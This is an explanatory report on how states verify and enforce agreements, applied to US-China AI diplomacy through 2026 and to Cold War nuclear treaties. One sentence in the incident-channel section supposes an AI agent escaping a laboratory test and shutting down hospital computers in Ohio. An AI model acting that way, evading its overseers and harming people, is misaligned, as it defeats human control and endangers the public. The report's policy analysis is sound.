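# Holding rival and non-liberal states to agreements on AI

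## Why a state would keep a promise to a rival

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a promise between governments about how they, and the companies under their laws, will build or use AI. Proposals range from shared safety tests to a cap on the computing power used to train a single model. The United States and China, whose consent matters most, compete for military and economic advantage and have very different political systems. Before signing an agreement that requires major sacrifices, each would want to know what could make the other keep its word.

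Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model with more than a fixed amount of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models). Compliance is conduct that matches the promise, whatever the motive. If Chinese laboratories stay under the cap only because they cannot buy enough chips, China is still complying. Verification means gathering and assessing evidence on whether a party complies, for example through satellite pictures of data centres, chip sales records and visits by inspectors. Enforcement is what the other parties do to make a violator lose more than it gains. No police force has authority over the two governments, so if American intelligence found an oversized training run in Inner Mongolia, any response would have to come from Washington and whoever chose to join it.

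A non-liberal state lacks competitive elections, independent courts and a free press. China fits that description and the United States does not. The term refers to a state's institutions, not to how well it keeps treaties.

Whether two states are rivals is a separate question from whether they share a political system. Vietnam, a one-party state, is a close partner of the United States, and Saudi Arabia, a monarchy, has relied on Washington for its security for decades. States with similar systems also clash when their interests conflict. China and the Soviet Union shared an ideology but fought along their border in 1969, and Britain and the United States, both democracies, quarrelled bitterly over cruisers in the 1920s. Liberal states also walk away from agreements. *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* (Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2025) lists the American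 exits from the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal among recent examples. A Chinese negotiator would therefore also have reason to ask whether the United States is reliable.

### Do shared values matter?

The philosopher John Rawls thought that some non-liberal states could be trusted to keep treaties. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he described "decent" peoples, which are not liberal but wage no aggressive wars, respect basic human rights and consult their members in some organised way. His imagined example was a Muslim country called Kazanistan. A decent people accepts the same basic rules between nations as a liberal one, including the duty to keep treaties. An outlaw state rejects those rules and will go to war when war serves its interests, so it keeps its promises only while they are convenient. In practice, governments disagree about which states are decent and which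 are outlaws, and they may need the signature of a state they consider an outlaw.

Political scientists have argued that democratic institutions help hold a state to its promises. Voters who gain from cooperation can punish a leader who abandons it. Courts and legislatures make a commitment harder to undo. A free press and protected whistleblowers make a secret violation harder to hide, and so should make it less tempting. Autocrats, on this view, answer to a small group and guard their sovereignty more closely. But elections also bring in new leaders who disliked the old promise. Fairley and colleagues describe how populist and nationalist politicians can win votes by attacking international bodies, and autocrats have found such bodies useful for staying in power.

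A different tradition explains such promises without appealing to shared values. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), treated arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, who share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, limiting the damage if it comes and spending less on preparing for it. They were writing about Washington and Moscow at one of the worst points of the Cold War. The historian James Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the international system. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims that states pursue: disarmament, stability and advantage. Two governments can therefore sign the same text for different reasons, and one government can have several aims at once, as Maurer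 shows the Nixon administration did in the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) that cooperation between rival states depends on the pattern of interests, the number of players and the "shadow of the future", the weight that later dealings carry in today's decision. Later dealings carry more weight when the parties expect to keep meeting, when the stakes in each round are similar, and when each learns quickly and reliably what the other has done. None of these conditions requires a parliament, though whether having one helps is an empirical question.

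### Democracies and autocracies as treaty partners

The evidence on whether democracies keep their promises better than other states is mixed, and it depends heavily on how researchers measure reliability. Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, began with the old worry that changeable public opinion makes it hard for democracies to sustain commitments. He compared how long military alliances lasted and found that those between democracies endured longer than others. *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* challenges that reading. It argues that states write down an alliance when a written promise adds something, so a long-lived treaty may show only that its members needed one. It found that democracies were less reliable when judged by whether allies intervened in a war. Democracies also tend to write narrower alliance treaties with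 one another, promising to consult more often than to fight, which makes the treaties easier to keep.

For Washington and Beijing, it is more relevant to compare pairs of states. Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, built a game-theoretic model in which leaders differ in how well they can commit themselves, bear the consequences of a failed policy and adjust when circumstances change. The model predicted that two democracies, or two autocracies, would cooperate more readily than one of each, and data from COPDAB, a large database of friendly and hostile acts between states, fitted the prediction. That is discouraging for a mixed pair like the United States and China. But the database covers the early and middle Cold War, when many mixed pairs were on opposite sides, so it is hard to know how much of the pattern came from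 the difference in regimes and how much from the rivalry.

Fairley and colleagues cover the longest period, counting each state's full memberships in formal international organisations from 1816 to 2023. Over the whole period, in their most cautious estimate, a rise of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 democracy scale went with about one additional membership (the average state had 68 in 2023). When they repeated the analysis for every 11-year window, the link was strong just after the Second World War and again from the mid-1970s to the early 1990s, but mostly absent in other periods. They found no consistent link between democracy and leaving organisations. Membership is a weak stand-in for keeping a costly promise, but if elections and courts by their nature made states dependable, the link should be more consistent over time.

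Autocracies differ in how credibly they can commit. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that a leader's public word is credible when insiders can remove him for breaking it and foreigners can see this. The Soviet elite removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, but nobody in Pyongyang could have done the same to Kim Il Sung. Using records of military disputes from 1946 to 1999, Weeks measured how often the target of a threat answered with military action of its own, reasoning that states resist less when they believe the threat. The estimated chance of resistance was about 27% for threats from democracies and about the same for those from single-party states, compared with 37% for military regimes and 48% for personalist ones, where one man controls the security services and the top appointments. Mattes and Rodríguez, in *Autocracies and International Cooperation* (2014), found a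 similar pattern in post-Cold War data, in which single-party regimes were the more cooperative autocracies.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary citizens matter too. *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime (2020)* reports survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, in which empty threats and empty commitments carried a domestic cost for the government. However, survey respondents are told that their government backed down, and censors might keep that news from the public. Slantchev modelled how citizens learn whether a policy was good and concluded that, even in democracies, these costs depend on media that politicians cannot manipulate. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, which contains estimates for individual countries, also points to a free press as a factor in addition to regime type.

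These studies concern threats more than treaties, and a domestic audience that could punish a leader for backing down publicly cannot punish a secret violation it never hears about. Still, the studies give little support to the idea that a non-liberal state cannot make a credible promise. They do give a reason to examine how power works inside the particular state. China is formally a single-party state, but since it abolished presidential term limits in 2018, outsiders have had more reason to wonder whether Xi Jinping's colleagues could hold him to any commitment.

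### Muddle or temptation

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *On Compliance* (1993), argued that governments mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign, because they have worked to shape them to their own interests. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of money, staff or control over private actors, and the time it takes to change behaviour. They therefore recommended reporting, consultation, technical help and settlement of disputes over meaning. They thought sanctions were expensive, hard to organise and seldom worth it. Scholars call this the managerial school.

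George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accepted that compliance was high but suspected that this was because treaties required little. Nearly every driver would obey a speed limit of 300 kilometres an hour, but that would not show that the policing was effective. They wanted to measure the depth of an agreement, which is how far it moves a state from what it would have done without one. Their position, known as the enforcement school, is that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because a party gains more by cheating while others comply.

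The two accounts fit different promises. States would mostly comply with a pledge to develop AI responsibly but would argue about what it meant, so the managerial remedies would suit it. A cap on compute that stopped a laboratory from building a model it badly wanted would be deep in Downs's sense. It would still raise managerial problems, such as whether later training of the same model counts towards the cap, and a government looking for an excuse could use them. But a rival would worry first about the temptation to cheat, which can be analysed with a standard calculation.

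### When a promise enforces itself

Each party to a self-enforcing agreement keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off, given how the others would likely respond. *Credible Commitments and International Cooperation* (Leeds 2000) models when states can make such agreements, and when extra provisions can help by changing the parties' incentives. The simplest version of such a model needs only five quantities.

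Suppose two states decide each year whether to comply with an agreement. While both comply, each receives C a year. A state that cheats while the other complies receives T, which is larger than C. Each year, the other side has a probability q of detecting a violation. If it does, the agreement collapses and each state receives P a year from then on, which is smaller than C. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of benefit received next year. It is close to 1 for a government that expects to last a long time and cares about the future.

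Cheating for one year brings an immediate gain of T − C. Against that stands a chance q of losing C − P in every later year. A loss of one unit a year, starting next year and lasting for ever, is worth d + d² + d³ and so on, which adds up to d/(1 − d). Compliance pays when the expected loss is at least as big as the gain:

q × (d / (1 − d)) × (C − P) ≥ T − C

Rearranging gives the detection rate that the agreement needs:

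q ≥ ((1 − d) / d) × ((T − C) / (C − P))

The same condition applies to a state that plans to cheat every year until someone notices, because it makes the same bet each year.

If T = 5, C = 3 and P = 1, the second fraction is 2/2, or 1, so the required chance of detection depends only on patience. At d = 0.9 it must be at least 0.11 a year, so even quite sloppy monitoring is enough. At d = 0.6 it must be at least 0.67. Below d = 0.5 it would have to be greater than 1, so no inspections could be enough. The table adds two less favorable cases.

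| Discount factor d | Detection needed, T = 5 | Same, but only half of detected violations bring punishment | Detection needed, T = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | impossible (1.33) | impossible (2.00) |

The last column represents a prize worth much more than the deal's annual benefits, which is how some people see a decisive lead in AI. The third column concerns the assumption that everything else depends on, that the other side will carry out the punishment. The strength of the deterrent depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response, so a state that catches every violation and responds to half of them is no better off than one that catches half and responds to all of those.

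There are good reasons to doubt that the injured party would carry out the response. Collapse also drops the punisher from C to P, and once the violation is in the past, both sides would do better to repair the agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. A cheat who expects that reaction can discount the threat. The think tank sees this as a reason not to rely on such agreements at all. The formula supports the narrower conclusion that a treaty needs a response the injured party would want to carry out.

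The model also assumes that there are no false alarms, but a state that expects to be punished for things it did not do has less reason to comply. It further assumes that cheating brings a yearly gain and never a decisive advantage. In a breakout, when a state moves quickly from a permitted position to a forbidden capability, the cheating state may be so strong by the time the other side reacts that the punishment no longer hurts it.

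Regime type can affect both d and q. A ruler who fears a coup next spring may have a low d, and so may a president facing an election, while a party that expects to govern for generations may have a high one. Secrecy lowers q, and closed states do differ from open ones in this respect. Foreigners can learn a good deal about an American data centre from local newspapers, planning disputes and disgruntled employees. The obvious remedy for secrecy is to send inspectors.

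### Why states refuse inspectors

States have mostly armed without agreed limits, even though trust should hardly matter with enough inspection, because each side would detect a violation and respond at once. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that agreements are rare because inspection reveals more than compliance. Inspectors who come to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also learn how thick its walls are and where the guards stand.

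Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. Arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ in each period. If it succeeds, the armed state can extract better terms, worth W to it; if the watcher catches the attempt, the state is left with V. Keeping the deal saves both sides the cost of racing or fighting, and S is the value of that saving, which the watcher can use to reward restraint. In the notation used above, with q for the chance of detection, a deal without inspectors holds when

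d × [λ + q(1 − λ)] × S ≥ −k + d × λ × (W − V)

A state will keep its promise if the net temptation to arm is smaller than the reward it would lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance of losing it. A cheat loses the reward if its new weapons work and everyone sees them, or if they do not work yet but the rival finds out about them. If spies and satellites make detection likely enough, the agreement does not need inspectors inside the country. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal.

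If q is too low, the arming state can raise it by opening up, but openness also improves the watcher's prospects in a war. So openness has a minimum, below which the watcher cannot be confident of compliance, and a maximum, above which the watcher would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the bargain. An agreement with inspections can work when the minimum is lower than the maximum; otherwise, no level of inspection suits both sides and there is no agreement. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

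The model implies that if inspection gave away no secrets, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. This is more hopeful than the table above because the model's time periods are short, so a cheat who is caught immediately gains no more than it would have gained in an open race. The obstacle in this model is that the inspecting state cannot credibly promise not to misuse what it sees.

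Between the world wars, the Washington and London naval treaties limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships but did not provide for inspectors. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one. Only small excesses in tonnage could go unnoticed. The limits held back spending on large warships for over a decade, until political change in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon them.

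Limits on armies and air forces were harder to check. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and conscription gave a country trained men whom it could call up at short notice. Only inspectors could have checked such limits, and the powers knew that inspection could work, because the Allies had supervised German disarmament after 1919. Yet Britain, a parliamentary democracy with nothing illegal to hide, refused to be inspected. Its stocks of war material had run so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that if France saw this, it would stop believing in the British guarantee against a German attack.

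A closed state usually has more to lose from inspection. Coe and Vaynman contrast a country where civilian firms own the relevant sites and newspapers already report on most things with one where the army runs the sites, helps to keep the regime in power and conceals the state of the economy. The same visit harms the second country far more. Outsiders therefore learn little from its refusal, since a government that is cheating and one that only fears exposure will both refuse inspection.

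It is debatable how much of the history this explains. Coe and Vaynman take their evidence from Iraq after the Gulf War, the interwar powers and the Cold War, and they calculate that the arms races in those settings account for almost 40% of world military spending over two centuries. They chose the settings for their variety, and they concede that records of internal Soviet discussions are harder to find than American ones. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics, particularly on hawks who would accept no deal. Coe and Vaynman reply that the hawks have a case only because governments dare not accept inspections strict enough to satisfy them. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, also treats proving compliance without exposure to espionage as a central technical problem, but he first asks why adversaries negotiate at all.

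Coe and Vaynman see a few ways to ease the problem. Better sensors can raise q from outside the country, as satellites did in the Cold War. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state complies, provided that both sides trust it and neither has planted spies in it. Much also depends on what is being limited. They expect warships to be easier to control than cyber weapons of similar importance, because a warship is large, visible and hard to mistake for anything civilian. An AI model is more like a cyber weapon, since it is a file that can serve a hospital or an air force, though the data centre that trains it is a good deal closer to a warship.

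## What the United States, China and others have agreed on AI so far

No agreement between the United States and China limits how many chips a company may use or how capable its models may become. Since 2023 the two governments have joined declarations of principle, started talks, let them lapse and started them again. In November 2026, by the American account, they also reached an unwritten understanding about military AI. Nobody checks compliance with any of these commitments, and no party has agreed to a penalty for breaking them, so the table covers only what was promised, in what form, and who joined.

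| Arrangement | Promise | Form | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Cooperate on understanding the risks of advanced AI | Written declaration | Joined | Joined |
| Summits on military AI, 2023, 2024 and 2026 | Follow principles for responsible use | Written, not legally binding | Joined in 2023 and 2024 | Joined in 2023 only |
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | Keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Each government's account of a meeting | Joined | Joined |
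| UN scientific panel and global dialogue, 2025 | Publish reports and hold meetings | General Assembly resolution | Voted against the panel's members in 2026 | Supports both |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Hold talks and set up a line for incidents | Separate announcements | Joined | Joined |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Involve a human in any major military operation | Spoken | Joined | Joined, by the American account |
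| UN mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Work for two years on an "instrument" | Conference decision | Joined | Joined |

### Declarations of principle

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China, over the objections of some British politicians. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates joined the United States, Britain and India in warning that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to identify risks together, build a shared scientific understanding of them and develop national policies, which could differ. These promises would be hard to break, because a government that let its companies train whatever they liked could still claim to be studying the risks.

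The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, in which a group of scientists chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviews the evidence on what AI systems can do and what could go wrong. About 30 governments, including China's, nominated advisers. The scientists do not assess whether any government has done what it promised at Bletchley.

Support for later declarations shifted. In May 2024 China attended the follow-up summit in Seoul but did not join the ministers' statement. In February 2025 it signed the Paris summit's declaration, while the United States and Britain refused.

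A separate series of summits deals with military use of AI. The United States and China both endorsed the first call to action, in The Hague in 2023. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a "blueprint for action" that included human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but China declined. In February 2026, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to hold themselves back while their adversaries press ahead. Both powers turned down a text they could have ignored without penalty. They may have feared that non-binding principles would become binding rules, or seen little to gain from endorsing them.

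In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists to summarise research on AI each year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with its first meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly confined both to non-military uses, and the panel may inform governments but not tell them what to do. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel could still help a later treaty, because inspectors would need an agreed description of dangerous capabilities before they could search for them.

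### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, since 2014. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objector can block a new rule, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains.

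The parties held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, where most governments wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. In a General Assembly committee a month earlier, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations, according to a Red Cross statement quoted in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes, from the perspective of a supporter of such rules, how the two countries cut down the conference's draft over the week. At about two o'clock on the last morning, the draft still included a commitment to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three both had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate,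 by consensus, an instrument".

Government experts now have two years to draft this instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called that a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Løvold sees a process that Washington or Moscow can veto at any time. Both descriptions are accurate, and nothing in the process obliges any state to change a weapon before 2028. The conference was also supposed to review how the parties were carrying out the existing convention, but A News reports that procedural disputes prevented it.

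The two camps did not divide by political system. A campaign group estimated that only about a dozen states opposed a binding instrument, among them the United States, Israel and Russia (Edwards 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). China and Iran supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by *The Guardian*. Diplomats quoted there accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the American delegates were looking for a text that everyone could accept.

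The ban China supports is narrow, however. In papers for the Geneva talks, it has described the weapons it would ban as lethal systems that work without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped once launched, kill indiscriminately and evolve beyond what their makers expected. A drone that hunts on its own but has an off switch would fall outside that description, so China could accept such a ban and still build nearly everything its army might want.

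### The first round of talks, 2023 to 2024

According to Fudan University, direct talks on AI between the United States and China go back to a November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in San Francisco. Officials met in Geneva the following May, where the Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese about export controls on chips. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that the Chinese side sent mainly diplomats from the Foreign Ministry's North American department, rather than the officials who usually negotiate on technical AI governance.

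In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included this in its own written account of the meeting, but they signed no common document. The newsletter AI Safety in China credits the Geneva talks with producing the affirmation.

The statement did not change US nuclear policy, which already required a human in the loop. China had not said as much in public before, and American officials had been pressing it to do so. Outsiders could not verify the promise by the usual means, because satellite images can reveal missile silos but not whether a person or a program would order a launch. The main reason to expect compliance is that neither leader is likely to want a machine to make this decision for him.

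The United States and China agreed in August 2024 to hold a second round of AI talks, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reported at the time. The talks did not take place. According to AI Safety in China, the two sides had no formal discussion of AI risks for two years after the Geneva meeting.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later a Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, spoke more specifically of a "protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent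 AI risks* (2026). That is easier to agree on than limits on the two states themselves, because both lose if a terrorist group gets hold of such a model.

The dialogue began in September as part of the trade talks. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead those talks, set it up and held a first session, according to a Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the result.

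ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical. Both provide for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and for a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November 2026, and the Chinese State Council "in" November. The conspicuous difference is that the American text uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, throughout, while the Chinese text uses AI.

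Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a channel for "SI incidents" could in theory cover much less than one for "AI incidents". Trump uses the term for all AI, so a real disagreement is unlikely. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term, while the Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The two governments could also give different accounts of a conversation about weapons.

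Both texts leave open how the channel will work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date and did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. By contrast, the memorandum Washington and Moscow signed in 1963 to set up their nuclear hotline had an annex specifying the cable route, the backup radio link and the teleprinters.

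Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a Chinese laboratory and shuts down hospital computers in Ohio. With a working channel, Beijing could explain the accident before Washington treated it as an attack. Bessent seems to have something similar in mind. He named uncontrollable AI agents as a possible topic for the talks, along with the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But a useful explanation would reveal something about what the laboratory was building, which is a milder form of Coe and Vaynman's problem of inspections that expose too much. Both governments would also have to be willing to use the channel. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

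### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, three days after Washington further restricted China's access to advanced chips. According to the Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

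Bessent went further in a television interview the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, so the only public record of what China promised is one American official's description.

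Even that description is unclear. Earlier in the interview Bessent had said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, which is a much wider promise than one about major operations. He did not define "major" or "involved". If the promise covers only major operations, a general could approve an air campaign and let software choose a thousand targets the same day, and both states would be keeping their word. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

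The understanding looks shallow by the standard Downs and his colleagues proposed. Neither government had announced any plan to let software start a war, so neither gave up anything it was known to want. A breach would also be very hard to prove, because the evidence would be in the records of a rival's command posts.

Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would take place, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At a meeting with Vladimir Putin on the same trip, the three leaders agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks.

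### What the two governments say they want

China set out its basic position in the Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023. It asks states to respect one another's sovereignty and laws when they supply AI products abroad. It holds that all countries, whatever their size or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposes "exclusive groups" and technological monopolies that keep others from doing so. It also supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. According to Yeni Şafak, Guo repeated in September 2026 that the UN should have a central role, but also called the talks with Washington an "important pathway".

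The American government rejects that role for the UN. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

China and the United States both want to keep outsiders from deciding what AI they may build. China favours the UN, where every state has one vote in the General Assembly and the United States is often outnumbered. The United States prefers to deal with China directly, or to accept no limits at all.

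Neither the United States nor China has offered to slow down AI development. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. Xi was more cautious that week, speaking of a responsibility to "develop and manage AI for good" and to keep it under human control. Official Chinese statements regularly pair development with governance, and the claim to an equal right to develop makes a pause awkward. A cap on compute at today's levels would preserve whatever lead American companies have, and Beijing could call it another barrier. Bessent described that lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times. A government that sees its lead as protection has an obvious reason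 to refuse a cap that would let its rival catch up.

### Do talks without checks help?

Supporters of the dialogue can argue that officials who meet regularly learn whom to call, what the other side means by its terms and which requests it will never accept. Chayes and Chayes would expect this to prevent many breaches, because they blamed most breaches on confusion rather than bad faith. There is some evidence for this view. The two sides held one day of talks in Geneva before the nuclear statement in Lima. Since then, under an American president who has little else in common with his predecessor, the idea of human control has spread from nuclear weapons to military operations.

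Talks can also make a later treaty more stable. In practice, monitoring would produce many false alarms, which the calculation in the previous section left out. A communication channel they had already tested would help the two governments tell an accident from a violation, but it would not help catch a government that cheated and said nothing.

The opposing argument is that talks let governments look responsible while they avoid obligations. For example, in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, American delegates told the Geneva conference that the two presidents had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, yet they resisted a binding treaty, according to Antena 3. But the Shenzhen talks did not cause that resistance. Edwards had reported three days earlier that Washington was expected to oppose negotiations. The talks gave the delegates something to cite, but they would probably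 have voted the same way without them.

Substitution does serious harm only where a binding agreement was within reach, and there is little sign that one was. The claim about habits also has a weakness, since the habit did not last. The second round of talks agreed in 2024 never happened, and the dialogue that replaced it is part of the trade negotiations. Arms control officials could have led the dialogue instead. *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that the head of China's arms control department chaired its AI talks with Britain in May 2025. Such officials would be better placed than trade negotiators to discuss verification, and a quarrel over tariffs would be less likely to stop their meetings.

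The talks seem worth having, mainly because they require little of either side and an accident could happen before any treaty exists. But they don't give either side much reason to trust the other's restraint. Both would have more reason if the two governments published, in the same words, a definition of an incident or a list of the military decisions that humans must make. The leaders could meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and the trade truce that protects their dialogue expires in January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

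## Nuclear arms limits between Washington and Moscow

For most of the period from 1972 to 2026, agreements limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union, whose obligations Russia took over in 1991. Unlike the declarations on AI, these agreements set numerical limits, and each side had some way of counting the other's weapons. The table lists the main agreements.

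| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and other remote sensors | Expired in 1977, though both sides kept observing it |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | The same | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Long-range missile launchers and bombers | The same | Never entered into force; the United States stopped observing it in 1986 |
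| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The same, plus inspections until 2001 | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | The same, plus inspections | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | The same, plus inspections | Expired in 2026 |

### Counting from space

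In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two sites, later reduced to one, for shooting down incoming missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. If neither country could defend itself, neither would dare to attack first or need extra missiles to get through the other's defences.

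The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors, so the negotiators limited things that satellites could see. A missile could sit unnoticed in a warehouse, but digging a silo took months, and a submarine had a fixed number of launch tubes. Both agreements relied on national technical means, which are the satellites, sensors and other tools a state uses to watch another without entering its territory. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to deliberately hide weapons from them.

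Washington and Moscow took their complaints to a private commission in Geneva. In the 1970s the Soviet side objected to shelters that American crews had put over missile silos while working on them. Washington denied hiding anything but made the shelters smaller. Chayes and Chayes would recognise this as an ordinary compliance problem, which the parties could solve by talking.

Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so SALT II used a counting rule. Once a state had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher for that type counted against a special ceiling. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both governments broadly observed it until 1986, when Ronald Reagan deliberately exceeded one of its ceilings, citing Soviet violations of this and other agreements.

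### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty also restricted large radars, because they take years to build and a nationwide defence would need several of them. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. From there, they could warn of an attack but would be badly placed to guide interceptors over the interior.

In mid-1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood about 750 kilometres from the nearest border, faced north-east across Soviet territory and looked much like a known early-warning radar. The Soviet government said the radar would track satellites, which the treaty permitted. Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that it was almost certainly a violation, and Moscow made similar charges about American radars in Greenland and Britain.

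The United States had good evidence but no quick way to enforce the treaty. It could have withdrawn, but the radar was still years from working and many in Congress wanted to keep the treaty. So American officials kept raising the matter, and eventually said they would not sign a new treaty on long-range weapons until the radar was gone. In September 1987 the Soviet government, under Mikhail Gorbachev, let American congressmen tour the unfinished radar. It stopped construction the following month. In September 1989 it agreed to dismantle the radar, and in October Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty. Soviet insiders later said the military had chosen the site because building in the far north would have cost more.

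The satellite evidence was already strong in 1983, but Moscow did not admit the violation for another six years. By 1989 the Soviet leadership had changed, and it wanted the new treaty that Washington was withholding.

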